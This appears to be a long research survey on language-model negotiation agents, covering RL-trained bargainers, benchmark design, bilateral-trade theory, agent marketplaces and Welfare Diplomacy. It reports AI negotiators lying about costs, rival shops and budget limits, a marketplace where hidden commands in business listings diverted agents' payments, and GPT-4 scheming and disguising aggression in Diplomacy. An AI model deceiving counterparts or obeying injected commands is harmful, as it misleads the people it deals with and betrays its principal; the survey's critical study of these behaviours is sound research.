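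The measure of success was price. With one round of coaching, Claude 1.3 raised its average selling price from $15.40 to $16.98, and GPT-4 as a buyer paid $3.00 less. Giving each seller three random suggestions from a list of ten written by the researchers worked about as well as giving it the critic's suggestions. Over five rounds of coaching, the sellers' agreement rates fell as their prices rose, a trade-off that Fu and colleagues point out. They set no reservation values, so nobody can calculate how much joint surplus was lost when talks failed.

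Some of the advice invited lying. One critic told its seller to mention other interested buyers. In the next game, that seller claimed that $15 would not cover its costs. A coached buyer claimed to have seen a similar balloon for $14 in another shop. The game, as the researchers describe it, has no costs, other shops or rival buyers. They present these moves as bargaining techniques, and the risk they discuss is that people may find it hard to oversee models that improve by themselves.

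### A buyer trained to take the surplus

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained the model itself. A *verifiable reward* is one that a program can calculate from the outcome, so that no person or model has to judge the conversation. Their buyer was a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters, which is mid-sized by current standards. Its reward for a deal was

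reward = (*B* − *P*) / |*B* − *C*|

where *B* is the buyer's budget, *P* the price and *C* the seller's cost. When a beneficial deal is possible, this is the buyer's share of the joint surplus. A buyer with a budget of $56 facing a cost of $23.24 earns 0.79 at a price of $30 and nothing at $56. If the budget is below the cost, any deal earns a negative reward. Walking away always earns zero, and an offer above the budget ends the talks with a reward of −1.

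The seller was an untrained copy of the same model. Software blocked any move that would have taken the seller below its cost, so the buyer could not profit from such mistakes. In each training step, the buyer negotiated eight times over each of 64 products, with at most six rounds per negotiation. The algorithm compared each result with the average for the same product and made the buyer's choices in above-average negotiations more likely. Sixty steps came to about 30,000 negotiations.

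Liu and colleagues describe four stages in the buyer's training. In the first 12 steps, the buyer learned to open far below its budget, and its share grew. Its offers then became so low that sellers kept walking away, and the agreement rate reached its lowest point between steps 12 and 20. Over the next ten steps, the buyer opened a little higher and closed more deals. In the second half of training, its opening offers fell again, but the agreement rate stayed around 90%.

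On 128 products it had not seen in training, the buyer took 83.85% of the surplus per deal and closed 91.99% of its negotiations. The strongest comparison models took between 33% and 44%, and the weakest took 5%. To estimate the gains from trade, the table treats the surplus on each product as 1 and multiplies the agreement rate by each side's average share. The estimates leave out the penalties in the reward.

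| Buyer | Joint gain (agreement rate) | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B, trained | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3 30B, untrained | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.56 |

The trained buyer's whole advantage over GPT-5.4 came at the seller's expense. About 31% of its improvement over the untrained buyer came from additional deals, and 69% came at the seller's expense. Some of the additional deals probably had little to do with bargaining, because the untrained buyer had exceeded its budget in about 10% of negotiations and training almost eliminated this. The buyer also learned to walk away when no beneficial deal existed. Both changes help any principal without harming the other side.

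Against a tougher seller, the trained buyer gained more, but joint surplus fell. When GPT-5.4 played the seller, the trained buyer earned more than twice the reward of a GPT-5.4 buyer (0.41 compared with 0.18) but closed 75.0% of its negotiations, compared with 91.4% for the GPT-5.4 buyer. With a seller told to beg, the trained buyer closed 77% and GPT-5.4 closed 89%. Liu and colleagues describe the other models' concessions to this seller as "artificial empathy". But with a seller told to refuse almost everything, the trained buyer closed 40% and GPT-5.4 closed 7%, so a persistent agent can also close deals that a more accommodating one would lose.

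### Anchoring, persistence and bluffing

Two published conversations about a bottle of cologne show how training changed the buyer. The untrained buyer offers $50, then announces that its maximum budget is $56 and pays that. The trained buyer opens at $10, goes up to $25, then says "$30? I can go no higher." The seller accepts. The joint surplus is $32.76 in both conversations, but training moved $26 of it from the seller to the buyer.

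Opening low and conceding slowly are not dishonest, and an agent that volunteers its principal's limit represents its principal poorly. But the buyer's claim that it could go no higher was false, because it could have paid another $26. Liu and colleagues treat that claim as part of a persuasive strategy. They report no test of how often the buyer's statements were true, before or after training.

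Without such a count, one conversation is weak evidence that training made the buyer less honest. The untrained seller also bluffs, saying it can't go below $30 when its cost is $23.24. The trained buyer's opening line, that it is tight on budget and would like to pay $10, closely follows a sample message in its instructions. But the reward for a deal depends only on the price and the two sides' limits, so a bluff that lowers the price earns as much as an honest argument that lowers it equally.

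The evidence for persuasion is also indirect. Liu and colleagues infer persuasion from the second half of training, when the buyer made lower opening offers without losing deals. A well-judged series of offers could produce the same pattern regardless of the messages sent with them. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to pair the same offers with plainer messages.

### The same kind of reward can give different results

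Own-side rewards don't always produce harder bargaining. Bergemann and colleagues also trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to negotiate. The models first imitated conversations in which DeepSeek-R1 bargained with itself, which made them much more demanding. When the larger model sold to GPT-4.1, its agreement rate fell from 97.3% to 49.3%. Reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1 then raised the rate to 99.0%, but the seller's share returned to about 40%, where it had started.

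Before training, the smaller model, as a seller, made a deal in 4.0% of negotiations with GPT-4.1 in which no beneficial deal existed. Imitation cut this to 0.5%, but reinforcement learning returned it to 4.0%. Bergemann and colleagues attribute the increase to the reward, which included the agent's share of the surplus, counted as zero if there was no deal or the deal was at a loss. Walking away therefore never earned more than agreeing, even to a bad price. The negative reward that Liu and colleagues used for deals at a loss avoids this problem.

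Rewarding a model for its own side's score can also lead to joint gains when a contract covers several issues. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained sellers based on Google's Gemma 4 to negotiate contracts with seven to ten issues. A seller's reward was its own utility, scaled from 0 for its worst possible contract to 1 for its best, or −0.3 if talks failed. Tabacof and Joglekar then tested the sellers against Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, which had not been training partners. The table compares each trained seller with its untrained version, using only negotiations in which both reached a deal. The *learning rate* controls how much the model changes at each training step.

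| Seller's size and learning rate | Change for seller | Change for buyer | Joint change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 billion, standard | +0.024 | 0.000 | +0.024 |
| 12 billion, standard | +0.065 | −0.057 | +0.008 |
| 31 billion, standard | +0.078 | −0.072 | +0.005 |
| 12 billion, tripled | +0.077 | −0.042 | +0.035 |
| 31 billion, tripled | +0.080 | −0.039 | +0.042 |
| 2.3 billion, ten times | +0.105 | −0.105 | 0.000 |

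At the standard rate, 88% and 93% of the two larger sellers' gains came from the buyer, and the changes in the joint total are too small to distinguish from zero. At the tripled rate, the buyer lost only about half as much as the seller gained, so the total rose. For the 31-billion-parameter model, the seller's score improved by almost the same amount at both rates (0.078 and 0.080), so one could not have seen the difference from the seller's score alone.

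The learning rate may not be the cause. The sellers at the tripled rate also trained for about half as many steps, each version was trained only once, and Tabacof and Joglekar chose this analysis after seeing the results. Whatever the cause, the reward did not distinguish between the two outcomes, because it left out the buyer's gain.

Competition among buyers can also increase joint gains. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, a seller trained on its own profit learned to set high price anchors and to probe several buyers to find the most profitable one. If the item goes to the buyer who values it most, the joint surplus grows, but a seller that bargains well may keep most of the increase.

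### How far the benchmarks are responsible

Researchers have begun using arena scores as training targets. Bergemann and colleagues present one environment for both benchmarking and training. Liu and colleagues took their products and price limits from Xia and colleagues' benchmark, which was built to measure bargaining ability. Tabacof and Joglekar rank their sellers by the main part of the reward used to train them. None of these studies shows that a leading AI company has trained a released model this way.

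It is harder to say whether the benchmarks caused any of this. A developer who wants a tough negotiator could think of rewarding low prices without a published benchmark, and the formula is simple. But the benchmarks did make the work easier by supplying realistic products, price limits and rivals to beat. Short talks and a score that a program can calculate make a benchmark convenient both for testing models and for supplying training rewards.

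Measuring one-sided gains is different from promoting them, but the distinction offers little protection, because anyone who publishes a one-sided negotiation score should expect somebody to train on it. Measurement is still useful, since Tabacof and Joglekar could show where their sellers' gains came from by measuring the buyers' losses.

### Other rewards and what they cost the principal

The simplest alternative is to reward the joint surplus. Maria's agent would then get the same reward at any agreed price for the piano, and few principals would want such an agent.

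A compromise is to reward the agent for its own side's gain plus only a fraction of the other side's. In the earlier example, agent Y held out for more and lost deals. It gained 0.52 for its principal and left 0.28 to the other side, while agent X gained 0.475 for each. X earns the higher reward if the other side's gain is weighted at more than 23% of the agent's own. In the two-issue example, a weight above 25% makes the 80/80 trade better than the 90/40 deal. The agent still tries to get a good price, because an extra euro for its principal counts for more than a euro lost by the other side. The principal gives up 0.045 per negotiation in the first example and 10 points in the second.

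Training on Nash welfare, the product of the two sides' gains, pushes the agent towards an even split when price is the only issue. If every deal had the average split, the buyer that Liu and colleagues trained would score about 0.12 on this measure and GPT-5.4 about 0.23, which reverses their order. Maria would get €120 less by settling at €800 instead of €920, and she could lose more if Tom lies. The simulator used in training has both reservation values, but in a real sale her agent has to estimate Tom's. If it believes his claim that he can't pay more than €700, the price with the highest Nash welfare appears to be €650.

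Another option is to have a model score the agreement. In *Learning to Negotiate* (2026), an external language model scores the final result from 0 to 5 against a rubric for collective values, and talks that reach no agreement within the turn limit score 0. Training then makes the messages that led to a good agreement more likely. This suits disputes that aren't about price, but the principal depends on which outcomes the judge model scores highly. Because failed talks score 0, the agent also gets no credit for refusing an agreement it should refuse.

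A penalty for false statements would target deception directly. In a simulated sale, the software stores each side's limit, so it could check a claim such as "I can go no higher" against the actual budget. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as a claim, since "that's my best offer" could describe either a limit or an intention. The principal would give up whatever its agent could have gained by bluffing. In the cologne example this may not have been much, because the seller had just asked for $35, $5 more than the final price. The agent could still decline to reveal its budget. But the penalty would miss the feigned interest that Lewis and colleagues found, because asking for a worthless book is not a false statement.

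Researchers can also train the counterpart, so that the agent can't rely on the weaknesses of a fixed opponent, but this is harder. When Lewis and colleagues updated both agents, the agents' messages drifted away from human language. Bergemann and colleagues kept their opponent fixed partly because two agents that learn together can settle into useless habits. Training both sides also doesn't guarantee cooperation. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), ordinary reinforcement learning with several learning agents consistently made models from different families greedier in social dilemmas, the class of games that includes the Prisoner's Dilemma.

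The same study adapts Advantage Alignment, a method that accounts for how an agent's behaviour affects what the others learn to do. Agents trained with it cooperated with cooperators, punished those who took advantage of them, and resisted even opponents trained to exploit them. Such an agent is more attractive to a principal than one that always gives way, although punishing a counterpart can mean giving up a deal worth accepting.

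## Whether bargaining skill cancels out when both sides have it

An agent trained to take most of the surplus does the most damage when the other side has no comparable agent. If both sides use such agents, their skills might offset each other and leave the principals no better or worse off than before. One-sided benchmarks would then do little harm, because everyone could use the agents these benchmarks help produce. The 2020 agenda makes a similar argument about coercion.

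### The agenda's answer to its own worry

Dafoe and colleagues are optimistic about large, widely shared gains in cooperative skill, a view they call the "Hypothesis that Broad Cooperative Competence is Beneficial". Part of their case is that cooperation by definition benefits its participants, while harm to outsiders is a side effect that the benefits will often outweigh. They also argue from history that larger cooperative structures, from single cells to modern states, seem to have done better than smaller parasitic ones.

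The remaining argument compares coercion to chess, where neither player gains much of an advantage if both train hard. Gains in coercive skill should cancel in the same way, while gains in cooperative skill add up and may even reinforce each other. Dafoe and colleagues think this argument applies best to skills that only transfer wealth. For destructive skills, they rely on deterrence to prevent their use, citing the restraint of nuclear powers. Hard bargaining over a price destroys nothing, so the argument should fit it better than it fits most threats.

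The argument assumes that both sides have equal access to bargaining skill and that the skill moves value between them without destroying any. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge both conditions, but they don't consider that two hard bargainers may fail to agree and lose the whole surplus. Acquiring skill can also leave both sides worse off, as when two firms each pay for a better negotiator and end up with the same contract as before.

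### What two shrewd bargainers lose

In a 1983 paper, Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analyzed a simple form of haggling. A seller writes down an asking price and a buyer writes down a bid, and neither sees the other's offer. If the bid is at least as high as the asking price, they trade at the midpoint. Otherwise there is no deal. The seller's cost *c* and the buyer's value *v* are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The seller knows *c* and the buyer knows *v*, but each knows only the range of the other's number.

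If both wrote down their true limits, they would trade whenever *v* exceeded *c*. Call the surplus *x* = *v* − *c*. Large surpluses are rarer than small ones, and the probability density of a positive surplus *x* is 1 − *x*. The average gain, counting no deal as zero, is therefore

∫₀¹ *x*(1 − *x*) d*x* = 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

But honesty is not in either party's interest. By bidding less than the item is worth, the buyer pays less when they trade, at the risk of losing the deal. Suppose the seller's asks are spread evenly over a range of width *w* that starts at *a*. A buyer who bids *b* within this range trades with probability (*b* − *a*)/*w*. The average ask in those trades is halfway between *a* and *b*, so the average price is (3*b* + *a*)/4. The buyer's expected gain is

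(*b* − *a*)/*w* × (*v* − (3*b* + *a*)/4).

Setting the derivative with respect to *b* to zero gives the best bid, 2*v*/3 + *a*/3. By the same reasoning, if the buyer's highest bid is *h*, the seller's best ask is 2*c*/3 + *h*/3.

The two rules have to be consistent. The lowest ask comes from a seller with no costs, so *a* = *h*/3. The highest bid comes from a buyer with a value of 1, so *h* = 2/3 + *a*/3. Together these give *a* = 1/4 and *h* = 3/4, and therefore

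bid = 2*v*/3 + 1/12

ask = 2*c*/3 + 1/4.

The bid reaches the ask only if *v* − *c* is at least 1/4. The parties lose every deal with a smaller surplus, and their average gain falls to

∫ *x*(1 − *x*) d*x* from 1/4 to 1 = 1/6 − 5/192 = 9/64.

This is about 84% (27/32) of the possible 1/6. The parties close only 56% of the deals that would benefit both, but the deals they miss are the least valuable.

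To apply this to the piano, suppose both limits could be anywhere from €0 to €1,000. Maria, whose minimum is €600, asks for €650. If Tom's maximum is €1,000, he bids €750 and they trade at €700. If his maximum is €800, he bids €617 and they don't trade, although a sale would have created a surplus of €200.

The table gives average gains on the same scale. In the middle row, the seller makes the best reply to an honest buyer.

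| Offers | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | €83 | €83 | €167 |
| Only the seller shades | €111 | €37 | €148 |
| Both shade | €70 | €70 | €141 |

When both sides shade their offers, they get equal amounts, as the chess comparison predicts, but each gets €13 less than if both had been honest. Neither can do better by being honest alone, because it would average only €53 against the other's shaded offers.

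The table also gives some support to the agenda's emphasis on broad distribution, because less joint gain is lost in this game when both sides are equally skilled than when one side has all the power. If the seller had all the bargaining power and could name a single take-it-or-leave-it price, its best price would be halfway between its cost and €1,000. The joint gain would then be only €125, with €83 going to the seller and €42 to the buyer.

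### Why better procedures can't fully solve this

Changing the rules of the talks would not avoid the loss. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, with limits spread evenly over the same range, no procedure can produce an average gain of more than 9/64. Their general theorem concerns four desirable properties of a trading procedure, which *Non-Excludable Bilateral Trade Between Groups* (2023) explains: both sides expect not to lose by taking part, both have reason to reveal their limits truthfully, the procedure needs no subsidy, and the parties trade exactly when the buyer values the item more than the seller does. No procedure has all four if the possible ranges of the two limits overlap, a condition that *Approximately Efficient Bilateral Trade* (2021) notes.

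With a subsidy, Tom and Maria could use a Groves mechanism, which Dafoe and colleagues mention as a payment rule that gives self-interested parties a reason to be honest. Tom would pay Maria's minimum of €600 for the piano, and Maria would receive Tom's maximum of €1,000. Neither could gain by lying, because each person's statement would affect only whether they trade, not what that person pays or receives. But an outsider would have to contribute the €400 difference, which equals their entire joint gain from the sale.

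The loss can exceed 16% when the limits follow other patterns. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best feasible procedure always captures at least half of the possible gains, and that no higher guarantee is possible.

Language models have not always bargained shrewdly enough to suffer this loss. For the ten evenly spaced limits that Deng and colleagues used, a similar calculation gives a ceiling of about 92%, but their agents captured 92.7%. The agents could exceed the ceiling because it applies only to parties who make the most of every chance to mislead each other, which this 2023 model evidently did not do.

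### Why each principal still wants the tougher agent

A cross-play table, the kind of result an arena produces, can show the same problem. Suppose a deal is worth 1 and agents are either soft or tough. Two soft agents close 95% of their deals and split the surplus evenly. A tough agent closes 90% of its deals with soft agents and takes 65% of the surplus. Two tough agents split the surplus evenly but close only 70% of their deals. These figures are invented. Each cell shows the average gain for the principal who chooses the agent on the left.

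| Principal's agent | Against a soft agent | Against a tough agent |
|---|---|---|
| Soft | 0.475 | 0.315 |
| Tough | 0.585 | 0.350 |

The tough agent earns more against either opponent, just as claiming value does in the Negotiator's Dilemma. But if every principal chooses the tough agent, each gets 0.35 instead of 0.475.

An arena that ranks agents by their own gain would put the tough agent first whatever the mix of opponents. If half the field is tough, a tough agent averages 0.468 and a soft one 0.395. The tough agent is the better choice for its principal, although it earns slightly less than each agent did when all were soft.

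Toughness only partly cancels out when both agents have it. Two tough agents get equal shares, but they reach agreement 70% of the time, compared with 95% for two soft agents. If tough pairs also reached agreement 95% of the time, toughness would be harmless once everyone had it, and the agenda's argument would hold. If they did so less than 63% of the time, a soft agent would do better than a tough one against a tough opponent, just as a driver in Chicken does better to swerve when the other won't.

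Part of this pattern has appeared with real agents. Against a GPT-5.4 seller, the buyer that Liu, Chen and colleagues trained closed fewer deals than a GPT-5.4 buyer but earned more for its principal. The two sides together lost about a sixth of the surplus they would otherwise have had.

### Stronger models find better contracts

Liang and Xu's supply-chain experiments are the best evidence in favor of the arenas. They suggest that progress in language models does more than make agents tougher negotiators.

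In these experiments, a seller can produce goods for $30 a unit and a buyer can resell them for $60. The buyer knows whether demand will be high, around 80 units, or low, around 40, but the seller doesn't. The payment in a contract only divides the surplus, but the quantity affects how large the surplus is, because ordering too little loses sales and ordering too much wastes production.

Liang and Xu tested a flagship, a mid-tier and a baseline model from each of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The table shows results for models negotiating with copies of themselves. A loss-making contract leaves at least one side worse off than no deal would.

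| Tier | Share of possible surplus | Average rounds | Share after a penalty for delay | Loss-making contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 98.9% | 3.25 | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier | 96.4% | 2.93 | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Baseline | 91.0% | 2.75 | 65.4% | 19.2% |

Stronger models created more value, mainly by choosing better terms. Across all nine models, 63% of the missing surplus came from poor terms in otherwise sensible contracts, 24% from failed talks, and 12% from loss-making contracts. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, two older models that don't reason before answering, made almost all the loss-making contracts. The third baseline model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, can reason and made such contracts in only 2.9% of its negotiations.

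The flagships' lead disappears if each round of delay reduces the value of a deal, because they take longer to agree. Liang and Xu describe this penalty as a stress test, not an estimate of the actual losses from waiting. Delay could cause large losses if people have to approve each offer, but much smaller ones if the agents negotiate on their own, since they can exchange a round of messages in seconds.

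Liang and Xu's study also allows a direct test of whether bargaining skill cancels out, because they paired GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini in both roles.

| Seller | Buyer | Buyer's share of the surplus |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 41.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | 35.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 37.9% |

If only the buyer upgrades from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2, its share rises by about ten points. If only the seller upgrades, the buyer's share falls by about seven. If both upgrade, the buyer's share falls by four, which means that much of the advantage cancels out. Pairs using different models reached agreement every time and realised about as much of the possible surplus as pairs using the same model.

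This supports the agenda's hypothesis, but the set-up favours it. Both sides know that the goods cost half of what they sell for, so they know that a beneficial contract exists. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem depends on uncertainty about whether one exists. In these experiments, a seller who holds out for a higher price runs little risk of losing a buyer who had nothing to gain by paying it.

Two principals may also be unevenly matched even when each buys a leading model. When the three companies' flagships negotiated with one another, Google's Gemini-3-Pro took 66.7% of the surplus as a buyer and 47.9% as a seller, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Max took only 27.3% as a seller.

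Principals can also change the division through their instructions. In these experiments, each agent was told how much both sides lose by waiting, and those figures explained 90% of the variation in shares that the design could account for. A principal can exaggerate its patience. When a deal really lost 30% of its value to the seller in each round, seven of the nine seller models earned more on average if they were told the loss was only 10%. Liang and Xu varied one side's instructions at a time, so they left open what happens when both sides exaggerate, which is the case where the invented tough agents do badly.

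### What happens when only one side has the better agent

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measures the financial effect of unequal bargaining skill. Models negotiated prices for real consumer products, from electronics to houses. Both sides received the retail price, but only the seller received the wholesale cost. DeepSeek-R1 was the strong agent, and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models were the weak ones. The comparison covers 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal.

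| Weak agent | Price when it buys from DeepSeek-R1 | Price when it sells to DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.1% higher | 14.1% lower |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.1% higher | 7.6% lower |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.1% higher | 6.9% lower |

The percentages are relative to the price that two copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed on. The right-hand column shows lost revenue, although Zhu and colleagues call it lost earnings. The seller's costs don't fall with the price, so the percentage loss of profit must be larger. The average price was about $1.4 million, so the houses dominate the result.

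Because the comparison leaves out failed talks, it shows how unequal skill shifts money between buyer and seller, but not whether it causes talks to fail. The study's other results suggest that tough bargaining can prevent some deals. OpenAI's o3 was the best at getting good prices in both roles, but as a seller it closed fewer deals than average at every buyer budget. Bergemann and colleagues, however, had found that o3 closed more deals than any other seller. Whether a strong bargainer loses deals seems to depend on the set-up as much as on the model.

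In a marketplace, an agent also has to find the right counterpart and resist manipulation. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft, simulates a market in which agents search for restaurants or contractors on behalf of fictional customers. A customer gets value only if the business meets all their requirements. GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash came close to the best possible result for customers when the search returned the three best matches. Every model did worse with a more realistic search.

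Some businesses in this market invented awards or customer reviews, or hid commands to the customer's agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was practically immune to these tactics. With GPT-4o and two small open models, the hidden commands often diverted all the payments to the dishonest business. The study shows that a weak agent can cost its principal far more than the few per cent that Zhu and colleagues measured for buyers, though it doesn't report how prices differ between strong and weak agents.

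Even the strong models accepted the first proposal they received in 60% to 100% of cases and almost never the third, which gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Bansal and colleagues warn of an arms race in response speed. If every business became equally fast, the advantage would cancel out, but they would all have paid for the speed and customers would be no better matched.

### Did the losing side notice?

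Unlike the two simulations, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had real customers who could notice a bad deal. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings, with a budget of $100 each. The agents negotiated without consulting them. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The employees later exchanged the goods sold in one of the all-Opus markets.

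For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12, so these are substantial differences. One buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bike when Haiku sold it and $65 for the same bike when Opus did.

The price effects nearly cancel. Together, the two estimates imply that switching both sides from Haiku to Opus would raise the average price by only 23 cents. Opus users also completed about two more deals each in the mixed markets, but it isn't clear that Opus created additional trade. The all-Opus market used for the real exchange produced 186 deals, while the other three markets averaged 199. Opus users may have taken some of their extra deals from Haiku users.

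People with the weaker agent apparently didn't notice their disadvantage. On a seven-point scale with "fair" at the midpoint, they rated Haiku's deals 4.06 on average and Opus's deals 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They had more information than a real customer would, because the survey showed them their results from all four markets.

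The evidence is limited, though. The participants were volunteers from a single company that sells both models, and only 52 finished the survey. They rated fairness on a scale that ran from unfair to one party to unfair to the other. If the two ends stood for the buyer and the seller, Haiku's disadvantages in each role would cancel out in the average. Satisfaction was slightly higher with Opus, and a study this small could have missed a real difference.

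If the result holds up, it weakens the argument that bargaining skill cancels out in practice. Chess players know when they have lost and can train harder, but someone who sells a bike for $38 and never learns that it could have sold for $65 has no reason to look for a better agent. The gap between the two sides may therefore persist even if the better agent is affordable.

### The case for protecting the principal

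Maria still has no reason to accept a weak agent. An honest seller facing shaded bids averages €53 instead of €70, and a soft agent facing a tough one gets 0.315 instead of 0.35. Maria can't change how other people's agents behave, and bargaining gently for the sake of joint welfare would mostly benefit whoever she bargains with.

Much of the protection that a better agent offers takes away nothing the other side could fairly claim. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model exceeded its buyer's budget in 11.8% of cases and sold below cost in 7.9%, compared with 2.2% and 0.7% for GPT-4.1. Refusing a harmful deal protects the principal without reducing the joint gain, and resisting hidden commands helps keep business with the firms that best suit the customer.

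Keeping limits secret protects each principal but reduces the total gain when everyone does it. Some of the buyers that Zhu and colleagues tested revealed a generous budget and then paid more than the retail price. But concealing limits also makes the sealed offers fail.

Better agents could also help people who are bad at bargaining or dislike it. In Project Deal, some participants told their agents to negotiate hard, while others wanted to seem friendly to their colleagues. Once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of the aggressive sellers, these instructions had no significant effect on prices. A shy person with a good agent may therefore do about as well as a pushy one. Anthropic acknowledges that this is in some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which people's characteristics and prompts did affect their agents' performance. Liang and Xu summarise that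 study as showing that agents can amplify differences between the people they represent.

Agents also make it practical to negotiate deals that nobody would otherwise take the time to negotiate, including small contracts between large firms and thousands of suppliers. Both sides can gain from such deals even if one gets the larger share, and price comparisons leave out this benefit. In Project Deal, 46% of the participants who were asked said they would pay for a similar service.

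Who gets the better agent still matters. Zhu and colleagues worry about consumers whose small on-device models negotiate with merchants' large cloud models. If better agents mainly go to people and firms that already bargain well, they will widen the gap between strong and weak bargainers.

An agent can protect its principal without being tough with everyone. Suppose a third type, a guarded agent, cooperates fully with soft agents and with its own kind, and gets 0.475 from each. Against a tough agent it insists on an equal split and closes 75% of its deals, so each side gets 0.375. A principal would then do better with a guarded agent than a tough one if all the other agents were guarded (0.475 rather than 0.375) or if they were all tough (0.375 rather than 0.35). A tough agent would still do better where there were enough soft agents to exploit, which is a reason to give weak bargainers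 better agents.

A guarded agent, like one trained on Nash welfare, has to recognise an equal split without knowing whether Tom's claimed limit of €700 is real. If it refuses €650 and Tom was telling the truth, both lose a deal that would have earned each of them €50.

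## Benchmarks built to reward joint welfare

Most negotiation arenas score an agent by what it gets, so readers have to work out whether both sides gained. A small community of researchers has built tests in which agents should do well only by cooperating. Jesse Clifton, who argued for differential progress in the 2022 seminar, co-wrote four of the studies below. Few of these tests involve haggling over a price, but they all face a problem that a better negotiation benchmark would have to solve, which is how to reward agents for increasing the total gain without also rewarding them for giving in.

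### Diplomacy without a winner

In the board game Diplomacy, players controlling seven European powers move armies and fleets to capture *supply centres*, the provinces that support their military units. Players can exchange private messages before each move. The first to hold 18 of the 34 centres wins, so an alliance can last only if its members settle for a draw. Researchers often use the game to test AI negotiators. When the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency funded research on AI Diplomacy, it listed deception among the skills of interest.

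Mukobi and colleagues proposed three criteria for a test of cooperative capabilities. First, all players should be able to do better by working together, and it should be rational for each of them to do so. Second, skilled play should depend more on abilities that help everyone cooperate than on betrayal or alliances against the other players. This criterion applies the idea of differential progress to game design. Third, players should face *bargaining problems*, in which they prefer different efficient outcomes and may all end up worse off if they can't agree on one.

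Standard Diplomacy does not reward joint welfare. One player's gain is always a loss for others, so the seven players as a group can't gain by cooperating or lose by failing to agree. Even temporary allies gain only at other players' expense.

To meet the criteria, Mukobi and colleagues created a variant, Welfare Diplomacy, by changing three rules. After each winter, every player receives

welfare points = supply centres − military units

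and the game ends after a fixed number of years. Players try to collect as many points as they can, and nobody wins. A power with five centres and five units earns nothing that year. With five centres and no units it earns five points, but it can't defend them.

A simpler change would be to score players on the centres they hold at the end, with each additional centre worth less than the last. Mukobi and colleagues rejected this because players could take the unclaimed centres and then do nothing. In their version, players also have to disarm without tempting anyone to attack.

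### Why disarmament can be rational

The first theorem about the game uses a simplified board. Each of at least six players starts with one unit on a home centre, next to an unclaimed centre, and the unclaimed centres all border one another. The players share a plan in which everyone takes the adjacent unclaimed centre in the first turn, waits until the winter of year *k*, then disbands all units and makes no further moves. If anyone deviates, the others seize that player's centres, so no one gains by deviating.

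In a game of *T* years, this plan is an equilibrium for every *k* from 1 to *T* except *T* − 2. If *k* is *T* − 2, a player may be able to rearm and take undefended centres too late for the others to retaliate. Disarming a year earlier is always a Pareto improvement, because players lose a point a year for each unit they own.

The better equilibria are also harder to sustain. If everyone waits until the last winter to disarm, the only tempting deviation is to disarm early, which the others can easily punish by occupying the undefended centres. If everyone disarms in the first year, a player could rearm and attack, and the others would have to coordinate a response. Higher welfare therefore requires agents that can punish as well as make peace. The proof covers only the simplified board, but Mukobi and colleagues conjecture that the full game has similar equilibria.

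A second theorem shows that the game can contain a bargaining problem. If two players border the same unclaimed centre, either one can get it in an efficient equilibrium, and each prefers the equilibrium in which it gets the centre. On the real board, Austria, Russia, Turkey and Italy probably face this problem in the Balkans.

### High welfare among doves

Mukobi and colleagues tested six models from 2022 and 2023: GPT-4, an untuned base version of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Claude Instant 1.2 and Llama 2 70B. In each game, one model played all seven powers for ten years, with three rounds of messages per turn. Each model played only five games.

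The score is Nash welfare with disagreement points of zero, so it is the product of the seven players' points per year. The researchers report its seventh root, which works like an average but drops to zero if any player earns nothing. To find the highest possible score, they wrote a policy that gives Italy four centres and every other power five, then disbands all units in the first winter. This policy scores the seventh root of 5⁶ × 4, or about 4.8 points per player per year.

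GPT-4 had the highest Nash welfare and Claude Instant 1.2 the lowest. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 beat a policy that moves at random, but many of the other models did not. The study's main finding, that the best models reach high welfare, therefore depends mainly on two models. Welfare was much lower when players could not send messages and tended to rise with more rounds of messages. This fits the conjecture in the 2020 agenda that cheap talk favours cooperation.

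Players captured far fewer centres from one another in Welfare Diplomacy than in the standard game. In one of GPT-4's standard games, England planned to play along with Germany while preparing a possible attack. In its messages, GPT-4 also described its aggressive moves as defensive. Mukobi and colleagues found no such scheming in the five welfare games they examined. The new rules changed the model's behaviour, but the count of captured centres is weaker evidence of its abilities, because a model that can scheme may have no reason to.

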